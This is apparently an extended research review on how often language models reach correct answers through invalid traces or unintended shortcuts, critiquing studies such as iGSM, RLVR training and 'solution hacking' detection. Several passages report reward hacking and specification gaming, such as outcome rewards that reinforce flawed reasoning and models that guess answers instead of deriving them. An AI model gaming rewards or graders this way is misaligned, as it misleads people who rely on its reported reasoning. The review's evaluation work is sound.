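Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can form abstractions based on what an instruction means, and that this refutes the strong claim that they are "stochastic parrots" that only recombine surface patterns. The exact matches and the letter-pair control support this conclusion well, because a model relying on familiar word sequences would have produced different outputs.

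Their other evidence is weaker. On an easier translation task, they showed that every model's output was closer to the right answer than random strings were. A model could do this by copying word parts from the prompt without applying the rules for combining them. The experiments also compare rule-following with only one kind of alternative. They make reliance on surface patterns unlikely in these tasks, but they don't establish which rule a model would find from examples alone.

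### Using a rule without stating it

English speakers say "a big red ball", not "a red big ball", but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. A model may also use a rule it cannot describe, or one it describes badly because the prompt asked for a short answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that uses a rule states it correctly 60% of the time, and a model that doesn't use it still states it 5% of the time. If the two are equally likely beforehand, failing to state the rule lowers the probability that the model used it from 50% to

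0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 30%

That is only modest evidence. Correctly stating the rule would raise the probability to 92%, but a model can state a rule and then fail to apply it, as o3 often did with pictures. Beger and colleagues found that the models' grids matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases they examined, so the statements are a reasonable guide to what the models did, though a grid, like "mesome", may match several rules at once.

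A model's internal activity may contain information that its explanation leaves out. Mondorf and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-27B's activity across grid puzzles after it had read the examples. At one of the later layers, 73% of the time, the activity was more similar for two puzzles that required the same kind of operation, such as recoloring, than for two that required different kinds. Chance is 50%. The activity evidently contained some information about the operation, but the researchers did not test whether the model used it to answer.

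In Hero's Journey, several models scored near zero for describing the rule but acted more successfully than people who had also failed to describe it. The models may have used the rule without being able to explain it, or they may have succeeded in another way. To investigate, Zheng and colleagues varied how much of the necessary evidence GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B received. A model that relies on the rule should improve until the examples are enough to determine the rule, and then level off. Performance rose with more evidence on most tasks, and on several it stopped improving once the examples were enough.

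The pattern was different in one weapon task, where the guardian's class decides whether its role determines the weapon's size or its color. The models did best with only part of the evidence, then got worse as they received more. This is how a model would perform if it copied a weapon from the examples. If the examples show three weapons, including the right one, picking one at random succeeds a third of the time. If they show six, it succeeds a sixth of the time. The decline is much stronger evidence that the models were not using the rule than a poor description of the rule would have been.

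## How often does a correct answer come with an invalid derivation?

When a model must discover a rule from examples, a grader may not know which derivation a correct answer required. Computer-generated word problems avoid this difficulty because the program that writes each problem also records which quantities determine the answer. A second program can then check whether a model's trace is *valid*, meaning its steps correctly derive the answer from the input.

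### Manatees in a salt marsh

iGSM is a large family of such problems, modeled on grade-school mathematics. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, illustrate it with a problem that states four facts:

- A manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees.
- A manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- An estuary has 2 walruses.
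- A salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is *modulo 23*, meaning only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts, so 21 + 18 = 39 becomes 16.

| Quantity | Depends on | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | nothing else | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | ilea per manatee | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | manatees per marsh | 21 |
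| Organs per manatee | salivary glands and ilea per manatee | 21 + 18 = 16 |
| Organs per marsh | manatees per marsh, organs per manatee | 21 × 16 = 14 |

The middle column is the problem's *dependency graph*, which records the quantities each calculation needs. The walruses are a distraction. The problem doesn't mention the last two quantities before the question, so a solver has to work out that a manatee's organs are its ilea plus its salivary glands.

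The checking program applies four tests to a trace. The trace must define every name before using it, use exactly the inputs in the dependency graph at each step, do the arithmetic correctly modulo 23, and end with the quantity in the question. The program separately compares the final answer with the true one.

Suppose a trace calculates the organs per manatee by adding the ilea to the manatees per marsh instead of to the salivary glands per manatee. This step makes no sense, since it adds animals to organs. But both numbers are 21, so the sum is still 16, the final answer is still 14, and only the test of the inputs catches the mistake.

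The program does not check how a step combines its inputs. One trace multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile, and it passed all four tests even though its answer was wrong. Other traces with this kind of error may have reached correct answers, in which case the program's count of invalid traces is slightly too low.

### Longer problems than in training

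Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model (124 million parameters) only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested it on 4,096 problems of each length. The last two rows of this table follow from their published counts.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Share of right answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
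| Share of all traces that were invalid | 1.2% | 19.8% | 57.6% |
| Share of invalid traces with a right answer | 41% | 32% | 32% |

Between 20 and 23 operations, the share of right answers with an invalid trace quadrupled because the model wrote more invalid traces and fewer valid ones. An invalid trace was no more likely to end in a right answer at 23 operations than at 20. At 23 operations, a right answer was still useful evidence of a valid trace, since 68% of right answers had one, compared with 6% of wrong answers.

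At that length, 51% of the invalid traces with right answers failed only when the program compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong inputs. The program could not read most of the others, for example because they used an undefined symbol. None of the invalid traces with right answers failed because of an arithmetic error, so a grader who checked only the arithmetic would have missed them all.

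The 377 traces with wrong inputs reached the right answer in four ways. In 234, the faulty step still gave the right number, as in the manatee example. In 119, the model later multiplied the wrong number by zero. In 20, the wrong number affected later steps but canceled out. In the other four, the model never used the wrong number again.

Invalid derivations reach the correct answer by coincidence unusually often in iGSM. There are only 23 possible values, and any product with a zero factor is zero, so about 15% of the problems have zero as their answer. With ordinary arithmetic and larger numbers, the same mistakes would more often produce a wrong answer.

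The 31.6% share of correct answers with invalid traces also depends on the model. It was 32% in a second training run and 29% in a run twice as long. But Ye and colleagues, who introduced iGSM, had reported a model that gave a correct answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of the 23-operation problems, compared with 39.7% in the newer experiment. Even if all of that model's other answers had been correct but had invalid traces, its share would have been only 23%. If a third of them had been correct, as in the newer experiment, its share would have been about 9%.

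### Training on damaged traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. *Swapped* traces came from unrelated problems. *Shuffled* traces kept the right words and numbers but had their opening sentences scrambled into a single block. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

| Training traces | Mixed problems of up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 23 operations |
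|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| No trace, only answers | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

No trace from the models trained on swapped or shuffled traces passed the checker. One model responded to a question about a shark's bones with three lines about canned peas and broth, then gave the right answer, 11.

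A model that wrote no trace at all did better than the 82% for swapped traces, which makes that figure less surprising. Both models solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but at 15 operations they did only slightly better than a model that always answered zero. They evidently solved the short problems internally, and the swapped traces did not help.

With 30% of the trace sentences shuffled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as without a trace. Its traces failed the check because the checker could not parse the scrambled opening, so the failure doesn't show that the calculation was wrong. In one trace, the readable part used two correct values from the scrambled block to reach the right answer. Shuffling the first 10% of sentences scrambled about 21% of the tokens, so most of each trace remained intact.

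A valid trace can also make a model's reasoning look better than it is. Ye and colleagues noticed that their models calculated only the quantities a question needed, and took this as a sign of planning. However, every training question asked about the last quantity in the chain, so a model could skip the unneeded quantities just by working toward the end.

To test this, Puduppully and colleagues changed the question but not the facts. If the manatee problem asks only for the salivary glands, the trace should stop after three steps. Among correctly answered 20-operation problems, the share with unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant facts. At least 89% of the unneeded quantities were ones used in answering the original question. The model had therefore learned a habit from its training questions, but a fairly weak one, since more than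 90% of the correctly answered problems still had no unneeded steps.

Puduppully and colleagues say that an invalid trace doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally, and that their experiments don't test whether traces are faithful. They also warn against applying their rates directly to leading models, because the models they studied were small and trained only on synthetic problems.

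### Small models on ordinary questions

Most questions have no dependency graph, so the evidence for them comes from judge models and human graders. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) collected 10,734 traces from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, the science test ARC, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. Judge models scored every step, and a trace counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

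By this measure, 50% of Mistral-7B's right answers had flawed reasoning, as did 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's. The figures for single tasks ranged from 44% for Mistral on GSM8K to 84% for Qwen on HotpotQA.

These rates could depend heavily on the threshold. A correct step scores 1, a partly flawed step 0.5, and a wrong step 0. Here are four possible traces in which every other step is correct:

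| Trace | Average score | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, one partly flawed | 0.75 | sound | flawed | flawed |
| 4 steps, one partly flawed | 0.88 | sound | sound | flawed |
| 4 steps, one wrong | 0.75 | sound | flawed | flawed |
| 6 steps, one wrong | 0.83 | sound | sound | flawed |

Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 but gives the rates only for 0.8. An average also ignores how much the argument depends on each step, so a long enough trace passes even if the whole argument relies on a wrong step, while a two-step trace fails because of a small flaw.

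The scoring is also unclear. The main text describes three judges that could give partial credit. The appendix lists different judges and a prompt that allows only a yes-or-no judgment of whether the context "fully and correctly" supports a step. The three judges agreed reasonably well with one another (kappa of 0.66), but Advani does not report how often they agreed with people.

In ReTraceQA, experts checked small models' reasoning traces and found flaws behind about 30% of correct answers, even though a single wrong step was enough to count. The 50% to 69% range comes from different questions and models, but the gap is a reason to treat it as a rough estimate that may well be too high.

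Advani's opening example is a model that calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and writes that the result is 12. Advani describes the error as using 0.2 instead of 0.15. But 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the written calculation doesn't produce the model's answer. A model that wrote this probably reached 12 in some other way.

### Does rewarding right answers improve the reasoning?

Training for reasoning models usually includes *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers but not the steps, and training makes the solutions with right answers more likely.

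Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this should still improve the reasoning. Let *p* be the share of solutions with correct reasoning, *α* the probability that correct reasoning leads to a right answer, and *β* the same probability for flawed reasoning. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is

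*pα* + (1 − *p*)*β*

Correct reasoning receives a reward (1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*) above this average, and flawed reasoning receives one *p*(*α* − *β*) below it. Training therefore favors correct reasoning whenever *α* is greater than *β*. With the invented values *p* = 40%, *α* = 90% and *β* = 30%, the average reward is 0.54. Correct reasoning then receives 0.36 more than the average, and flawed reasoning receives 0.24 less.

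But *β* is an average over many kinds of flawed reasoning. If one shortcut also leads to a right answer 90% of the time, it earns as much reward as correct reasoning, and training reinforces both equally. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) adds that a weak model may not finish a solution correctly even after correct intermediate steps. *α* is then low, and the correct steps may earn too little reward for the model to learn them.

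To test their argument, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after this kind of training. A common measure, *Pass@K*, is the probability that at least one of *K* attempts has the right answer. It rewards luck when *K* is large. A model with a 2% chance of a lucky answer on each attempt has an 87% chance of at least one in 100 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore introduced *CoT-Pass@K*, which requires at least one attempt with both a right answer and correct reasoning. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.)

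On two years of AIME problems, the untrained model's Pass@K caught up with the trained model's as the number of attempts grew, but the trained model's CoT-Pass@K stayed clearly higher even at 1,024 attempts. The difference was less apparent on two easier mathematics tests, and there was no improvement on a test with many physics problems.

In a separate training run, the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose steadily from the first steps, but more slowly than accuracy. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

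An 8-billion-parameter judge model graded all of this reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some difficult cases by hand, so the overall trend is fairly credible. The size of the gap is less certain, because the judge had to reject incomplete solutions as well as incorrect ones. Some of the improvement may have come from the graded model learning to write out its steps more fully.

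Other studies suggest that rewarding only final answers improves the reasoning less than the answers. According to Puduppully and colleagues, Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared rewarding final answers with rewarding individual steps on GSM8K. The two methods produced about the same number of wrong final answers, but rewarding only final answers led to more correct answers with incorrect steps.

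*Position* (2025), which argues against treating traces as a model's thoughts, describes an extreme case. Models learned to solve mazes from swapped traces and were then rewarded for correct solutions. Their accuracy improved, but their traces were still almost always invalid.

Rewards for right answers can also make traces less informative. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks. They removed the answer from each trace and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the question and once from the trace alone. If the trace is complete, the two answers should match. After training, the answers matched less often on 17 of the 40 tasks. On a matrix task, the model became more accurate while its traces shrank to vague plans without intermediate results.

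This test measures how complete a trace is, not whether it is valid, so a trace with a wrong step can pass. Traces reliably became more complete on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On tasks where traces stayed uninformative, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so the rewards had provided little incentive for useful steps. Training briefly on good traces beforehand made the traces more complete. Adding a reward for completeness did too, without reducing accuracy.

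Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, used GPT-4o to look for errors in the traces of a very small model before and after training on GSM8K. On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of the traces had no detected error after training, compared with 0% before. The 0% follows from their definition, which counts every trace with a wrong answer as incoherent. The 85% is also unreliable, because GPT-4o identified the type of error correctly in only 57.8% of the responses that people had labeled. The distinction between local coherence and global validity is still useful, because a trace can be coherent from one line to the next without being a valid solution, like the iGSM traces that failed only on their inputs.

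### Training on correct traces

If rewarding answers isn't enough, an obvious alternative is to train a model on correct traces. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested this in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, using questions about short texts. One text lists a man's jobs with their dates, and the question is where else he worked while at Haigazian University. A correct trace contains the question's type (here, one period "during" another), followed by the relevant fact quoted from the text. They trained two models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on right answers with correct traces, incorrect traces, or no traces.

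Training on correct traces did not reliably improve answers. On questions about dates, Qwen3-1.7B answered 52.9% correctly after training on correct traces, 60.3% without traces, and 63.9% after training on incorrect ones. On real search queries, correct traces worked best.

On bAbI, a set of simple reading exercises, 71.5% of one model's responses combined a right answer with an incorrect trace, and only 22.6% had both right. About 76% of its right answers therefore came with an incorrect trace, although it was trained on correct ones. The same kind of model answered more than 96% of these questions correctly without producing a trace, so a trace was rarely necessary.

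The standard for a correct trace was also strict. In one response, the model called the relation between two jobs "equal" instead of "during" but quoted the right fact, which is enough to answer the question. Some published figures also conflict. Bhambri and colleagues report correct traces with wrong answers in nearly 95% of one model's responses to the search queries, but also report that the model answered about a third of them correctly. Their study is good evidence that small models can learn to answer well while writing incorrect traces, but it doesn't reliably measure how often this happens.

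Giving a model the right answer doesn't reliably improve its reasoning. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models and found no consistent improvement in how well they detected wrong steps or in the quality of the reasoning traces they wrote.

### Larger models

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on recent large models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions in many subjects. Of their 237 solutions, 154 had right answers, and 24 of those (16%) contained at least one false step.

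Most of the false steps did not matter to the argument:

- Eight were in an approach that the model abandoned or in a step that it later corrected.
- Seven were in side remarks that the answer didn't need.
- Seven were mistakes in calculation or algebra too small to change the answer.
- Two undermined the argument for the answer.

In one of the last two cases, the question was how a mute clipped to a violin's bridge affects the instrument, including whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the vibration becomes weaker, which concerns amplitude, not frequency. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

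Only 1.3% of the right answers had an argument that failed in this way. The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Physicists marked 174 of the solutions, and two language models marked all of them after a debate. The two groups agreed on whether there was an error in only 79% of the solutions they both marked, and the lead author decided the label in 16 of the 24 cases. The graders also knew the right answers, which may have led them to overlook subtle errors.

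### Why the rates cannot be averaged

| Source | Models and task | What counts against a trace | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puduppully and colleagues | 124 million parameters, iGSM | Any failed test by the checker | 0.5% to 31.6% |
| Advani | 7 to 8 billion parameters, mathematics and general questions | Average step score below 0.8 | 50% to 69% |
| Bhambri and colleagues | 1 to 2 billion parameters, bAbI | Wrong question type or wrong facts | about 76% |
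| Wang and colleagues | Nemotron 3 Super, AIME 2026 | A fatal defect, according to a panel of judge models (average of 0.17 per trace) | at most 17% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three leading models, hard physics | Any false step | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | The same solutions | An error that undermines the argument | 1.3% |

The last two rows describe the same solutions, so the twelvefold difference between them comes entirely from the definition. The range in the iGSM row comes entirely from problem length. An average of these figures would depend mostly on which definitions and problem lengths researchers chose.

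The answer format also matters. Lee and colleagues found that errors in some models' traces seldom went unused on AIME, where the answer is a number, but went unused much more often on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. A model can describe a molecule incorrectly and still recognize the right option, so multiple-choice tests should produce more correct answers with flawed traces.

Some studies report the share of flawed traces that reach the right answer, whereas the table gives the share of right answers that have flawed traces. *GRACE* (2026) checks whether a supplied text supports each step of a trace, and reports that 49.5% of traces with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer.

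The share of right answers with flawed traces depends partly on how common flawed traces are, so it can't be calculated only from how often flawed traces end in right answers. Suppose all sound traces and half of flawed traces end in right answers. If 20 of 100 traces are flawed, 10 of the 90 right answers have a flawed trace, or 11%. If 80 are flawed, 40 of the 60 right answers do, or 67%.

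## When is an unintended method a shortcut?

A solution can contain no false step and still use a method the question writer did not intend. One objection to counting such solutions as shortcuts is that the unintended method may be perfectly good, or even better than the intended one.

In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro an open conjecture by Paul Erdős about *primitive sets*, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, everyone who had worked on the conjecture began with the same standard moves. The model instead proved it with a formula that was well known in related areas. A grader who required the standard moves would have failed this proof. The write-up was poor, and experts had to work out what it meant. *Primitive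 sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a general method and used it to prove a second conjecture, from 1966.

Other surprising solutions deserve no credit. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. They contrast this with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts and helped it beat a champion. They place the two on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart.

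School examiners handle the problem with rules. AQA's *A-level Mathematics Paper 2 Mark scheme* (2023) tells examiners to credit any valid method and to require a particular one only if the question does. Even an answer with no working gets full marks if a student could reasonably reach it that way and a wrong method would be very unlikely to produce it. When examiners want a particular kind of method, they say so in the question. Pearson (2025) gives the example of |3 − 2*x*| = 7 + *x*, in a question that warns against "relying entirely on calculator technology". A student who finds the correct roots, −4/3 and 10, with a calculator's equation solver gets no marks.

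### Solution hacking

*Right Answer, Wrong Method*, published by researchers at Alibaba in August 2026, proposes a definition for scientific problems. A *solution hack* reaches the right answer but, at an essential step, replaces the ability that the problem is meant to test with a strategy that experts would not accept. Experts may accept many strategies besides the one in the reference solution. The definition comes with three tests:

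- *Targeted crux*: does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem is meant to test? Guessing a minor intermediate value does not count.
- *Capability bypass*: does the solution avoid the ability in question, or does it just use that ability in an unexpected way?
- *Derivational support*: does the reasoning establish the answer independently, or does it only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

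The same technique can therefore be a hack in one solution and legitimate in another.

| Technique | Hack | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Trying candidates | The candidate fits, but nothing rules out its rivals | The check is conclusive |
| Quoting a formula | The model asserts the formula at the step where it should derive it | The model applies an established theorem that the task allows |
| Looking at cases | A few cases suggest a general claim | The cases cover every possibility, or a proof covers the rest |
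| Calculating numerically | A search replaces the expected derivation | The calculation checks a result already derived |

Suppose a student solves *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0 by trying whole numbers and finds that 2 and 3 work. A quadratic equation has at most two roots, so the search is complete. If the question instead asks for the largest solution of 2<sup>*x*</sup> = *x*², trying whole numbers gives 2 and 4. The right answer is 4, but the trials don't rule out a larger solution. The student also misses a third solution near −0.77.

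Two chemistry solutions in the study differ in the same way. In one, the model derived an equation relating the masses of the two parts of an unknown salt, then tried iron and used the equation to exclude other metals. In the other, the model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it fits, and stopped. Thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%) do not fit, but the model never calculated their percentages.

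The paper does not apply its distinction consistently. In its opening illustration, finding the roots of a quadratic by trying values counts as a hack, but its list of legitimate techniques includes trial roots when the check is conclusive.

### Finding six primes by search

The main mathematical example in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* has the same difficulty. The task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162.3, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until a product matched. The researchers say that this method fails all three tests, in part because the model verified "only that the discovered candidate matches the given product".

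But that check proves the answer, because a whole number has only one prime factorization, so no other primes could give the same product. The search was also narrower than it sounds. In a smaller version with three consecutive primes whose product is 1,001, the cube root of the product is just over 10, so at least one prime is below 10 and at least one is above. Only two runs of three consecutive primes satisfy this: 5 × 7 × 11 = 385 and 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. With six primes, there are only five runs to try.

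The solution therefore has derivational support, provided that the model did the calculations, which graders need to check. Another model-written solution included the claim that exhaustive testing had shown a number to be prime, but the number equals 23² × 1,867. An automatic auditor had accepted the claim, and an expert found the error by doing the arithmetic.

The other two tests depend on what the problem was supposed to measure. The researchers mention an "intended number-theoretic derivation" but do not describe it. If the problem writer wanted a method that avoids search, the solution gives no evidence that the model can use one. However, the prompt required only a step-by-step solution with full reasoning and did not rule out any method. Under AQA's rules, a correct search would deserve full marks. Calling this solution a hack is therefore unfair, and it is more natural to conclude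 that the problem doesn't isolate the ability it was meant to test.

Mathematicians accept exhaustive searches too. *Diversity of EML-type operators* (2026) cites one by Đoković, which disproved the Williamson conjecture by showing that a certain kind of matrix of order 35 does not exist. The paper also uses a fast numerical search to find candidate formulas, but it verifies the successful one separately because rounding errors can make a wrong formula appear to fit.

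### What the experts found

To see how common hacks are, the Alibaba researchers collected solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts with PhDs in the relevant field labeled 300 of them and judged 35.2% to be hacks. The rate was 45.9% in mathematics, 26.5% in physics and 33.0% in chemistry.

The researchers deliberately oversampled suspicious cases, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models took shortcuts. An automatic auditor had flagged 107 of the 300 cases. After adjusting for the oversampling, the researchers estimate rates of about 37%, 22% and 38% for the three subjects.

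The estimates also rely on a single expert's label for each solution. The experts reviewed their own labels, but nobody measured how often two of them would agree. Some disagreement seems inevitable, since the experts marked certain cases as borderline, and a panel could easily disagree about the six primes. In chemistry, the initial auditor agreed with the experts barely more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.16). The auditor may have been poor at chemistry, but inconsistent expert labels would also lower agreement.

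### How well the detector works

For the full study, the researchers built a detector from the same three models. Each model receives the problem and a solution, but not the reference answer, and a majority vote decides whether the solution is a hack. No model votes on its own solutions, so those count as hacks only if both other models flag them.

The detector found 61% of the hacks that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. It agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labels, but labeling every solution clean would have matched them on 65%.

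The researchers describe their reported rates as lower bounds because the detector's misses outnumbered its false alarms in a sample where more than a third of the solutions were hacks. At the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses if fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks. But the error rates probably vary, since the detector flagged only 12.3% of Kimi-K3's solutions, which would be very unlikely if it wrongly flagged 17% of clean ones everywhere.

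The detector flagged 2.2% of 603 solutions to easy textbook problems, which is good evidence that it doesn't flag solutions indiscriminately. It flagged 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). These two figures come from eleven models, including weak ones such as GPT-4.1, while only leading models attempted the easy problems. For the strongest version from each model family alone, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%, so hacks were still much more common on harder problems.

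Factors other than difficulty also affect the hacking rate, which was 16% on PHYBench, a very hard physics test, and 42% on HLE's mathematics questions. The researchers suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than the formulas PHYBench requires. This would make hacking related to the strategies models use when they see only the answer options.

All of these rates include wrong answers, even though an answer must be correct to count as a hack. Among correct answers, the detector flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1).

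These rates are much higher than the one in Yeadon and colleagues' study, which found that the supporting argument failed for 1.3% of right answers. The closest comparison is physics, where the detector flagged 5.2% of the right answers from the three models on the panel. Yeadon and colleagues were looking for false steps, and a hack can be free of them. In one physics problem, a model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It wrote "I've seen this", correctly gave the shape as a parabola from memory, and added a two-line justification instead of a derivation.

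### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

The researchers also report *derivation-adjusted accuracy*, the share of all answers that are both correct and not hacked:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of right answers that are hacks)

For GPT-5.5, this is 48.1% × (1 − 0.21) = 38.0%. The table shows the six most accurate models.

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers flagged as hacks | Adjusted accuracy |
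|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |

GPT-5.5 is ahead of Kimi-K3 on accuracy but behind after the adjustment, so the choice of score can reverse a ranking. However, this reversal is weak evidence that Kimi-K3 reasons better. Each model produced about 320 solutions. GPT-5.5 leads by four answers on accuracy, and Kimi-K3 leads by twelve after the adjustment, or about four percentage points. If we treat the two sets of results as independent samples, the uncertainty in the adjusted gap is nearly eight points in either direction.

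Kimi-K3 also gave no response to 7.2% of the problems. If the published scores leave those problems out, counting them as failures would lower its adjusted accuracy to 38.7%, nearly equal to GPT-5.5's.

The experts also did not label any solutions from these two models, so the detector's error rates on them are unknown. Correcting for those error rates would add uncertainty even if they were known. As Fiedler notes, the variance of a corrected rate is proportional to 1/(*d* − *f*)², where *d* is the share of hacks that the detector catches and *f* is the share of clean solutions that it flags. Here *d* − *f* is 0.44, which makes the variance about five times as large.

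Gemini's rise from fifth place to second may be partly due to the voting rule. Flagging a Gemini solution required both of the other judges to agree, while flagging one from GPT-5.5 or Kimi-K3 required only two of three judges.

### Telling models not to take shortcuts

Models may take shortcuts because they can't derive the answer, or because nothing in the prompt tells them not to. To investigate, the researchers wrote four instructions that discourage shortcuts and gave them to the three models on the panel. Each lets a model abstain if it cannot solve the problem rigorously. The strictest tells the model to name the principle the problem tests, derive the answer from it, and label each key step as derived or guessed.

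On a set of hard mathematics problems, the strongest instruction cut accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of problems answered correctly without a hack fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%, and the models abstained on 27.3% of the problems. The researchers conclude that much of the lost score had come from shortcuts. But by their figures, correct answers with a hack fell by 7.3 percentage points and those without one by 6.0, so nearly half of the loss was in answers that the detector accepted.

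Those figures appear only in the paper's introduction. Its detailed results for the strictest instruction are different:

| Problems | Accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Share of the lost accuracy that was hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics subset, from the introduction | 50.6% → 37.3% | 41.2% → 35.2% | 55% |
| Mathematics, detailed results | 52.8% → 44.0% | 41.8% → 40.6% | 86% |
| All three subjects, detailed results | 41.5% → 33.3% | 34.7% → 31.3% | 59% |

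The detailed mathematics results support the researchers' conclusion much better than the figures in their introduction.

They also argue that the models could not have derived most of the hacked answers. If the models could have, banning shortcuts should have turned hacks into proper solutions and raised adjusted accuracy. Adjusted accuracy stayed flat on HLE, but one instruction raised it from 51.9% to 56.2% on competition mathematics, so some shortcuts there had probably replaced derivations that the models could produce.

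A flat score is only suggestive, because an instruction can make a model too cautious. In physics, where few right answers were hacks to begin with, the strictest instruction lowered adjusted accuracy from 26.7% to 20.9%. Some models must have given up on problems they could otherwise solve.

A milder instruction did less harm. It states that credit depends on reasoning that forces the answer, but it allows exhaustive search where that is the intended method. Across the three subjects, it cut the share of all solutions flagged as hacks from 22.3% to 12.6%, while adjusted accuracy rose slightly from 34.7% to 35.1%. In physics, however, adjusted accuracy still fell to 22.9%. Like Pearson's warning about calculators, the instruction also specifies in advance what counts, so a low score is fairer evidence that the model lacks the ability.

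### Three reasons to score an answer

Whether an unintended method deserves credit depends on why someone is scoring the answer. Exam boards word questions differently for different purposes. In OCR's *Command words*, "find" means a result needs no justification, "determine" means it does, and "show detailed reasoning" requires a complete analytical method. Tests of language models seldom make these distinctions, although the same three purposes apply.

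| Purpose | Suitable scoring | Six primes found by search | Thallium salt recalled and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true answer | Accuracy | credit | credit |
| A justified answer | A check of the argument that accepts any valid method | credit | no credit |
| Evidence of an ability | Problems that require the ability, with stated rules about methods | depends on the ability | little or none for deriving the salt |

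Someone who only needs a true answer, such as which salt is in a bottle, can ignore how the model chose it as long as it is right. Accuracy is then the right score, and derivation-adjusted accuracy would make a useful model look worse than it is. But test accuracy is weak evidence that a new answer is right if the new problem differs from those in the test, so that answer would need a separate check.

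**A justified answer.** A mathematician who needs a proof should accept any argument that works. Proof graders already have rules for this. A grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) describes the reference solution as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity". *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) tells human judges to reject a solution that generalizes from a pattern without proving it, but to allow theorems they can easily find online. *RefGrader* (2025) reports that automatic grading of competition proofs improved substantially when the grader had several reference solutions, partly because an incomplete proof is hard to judge against one that takes a different approach.

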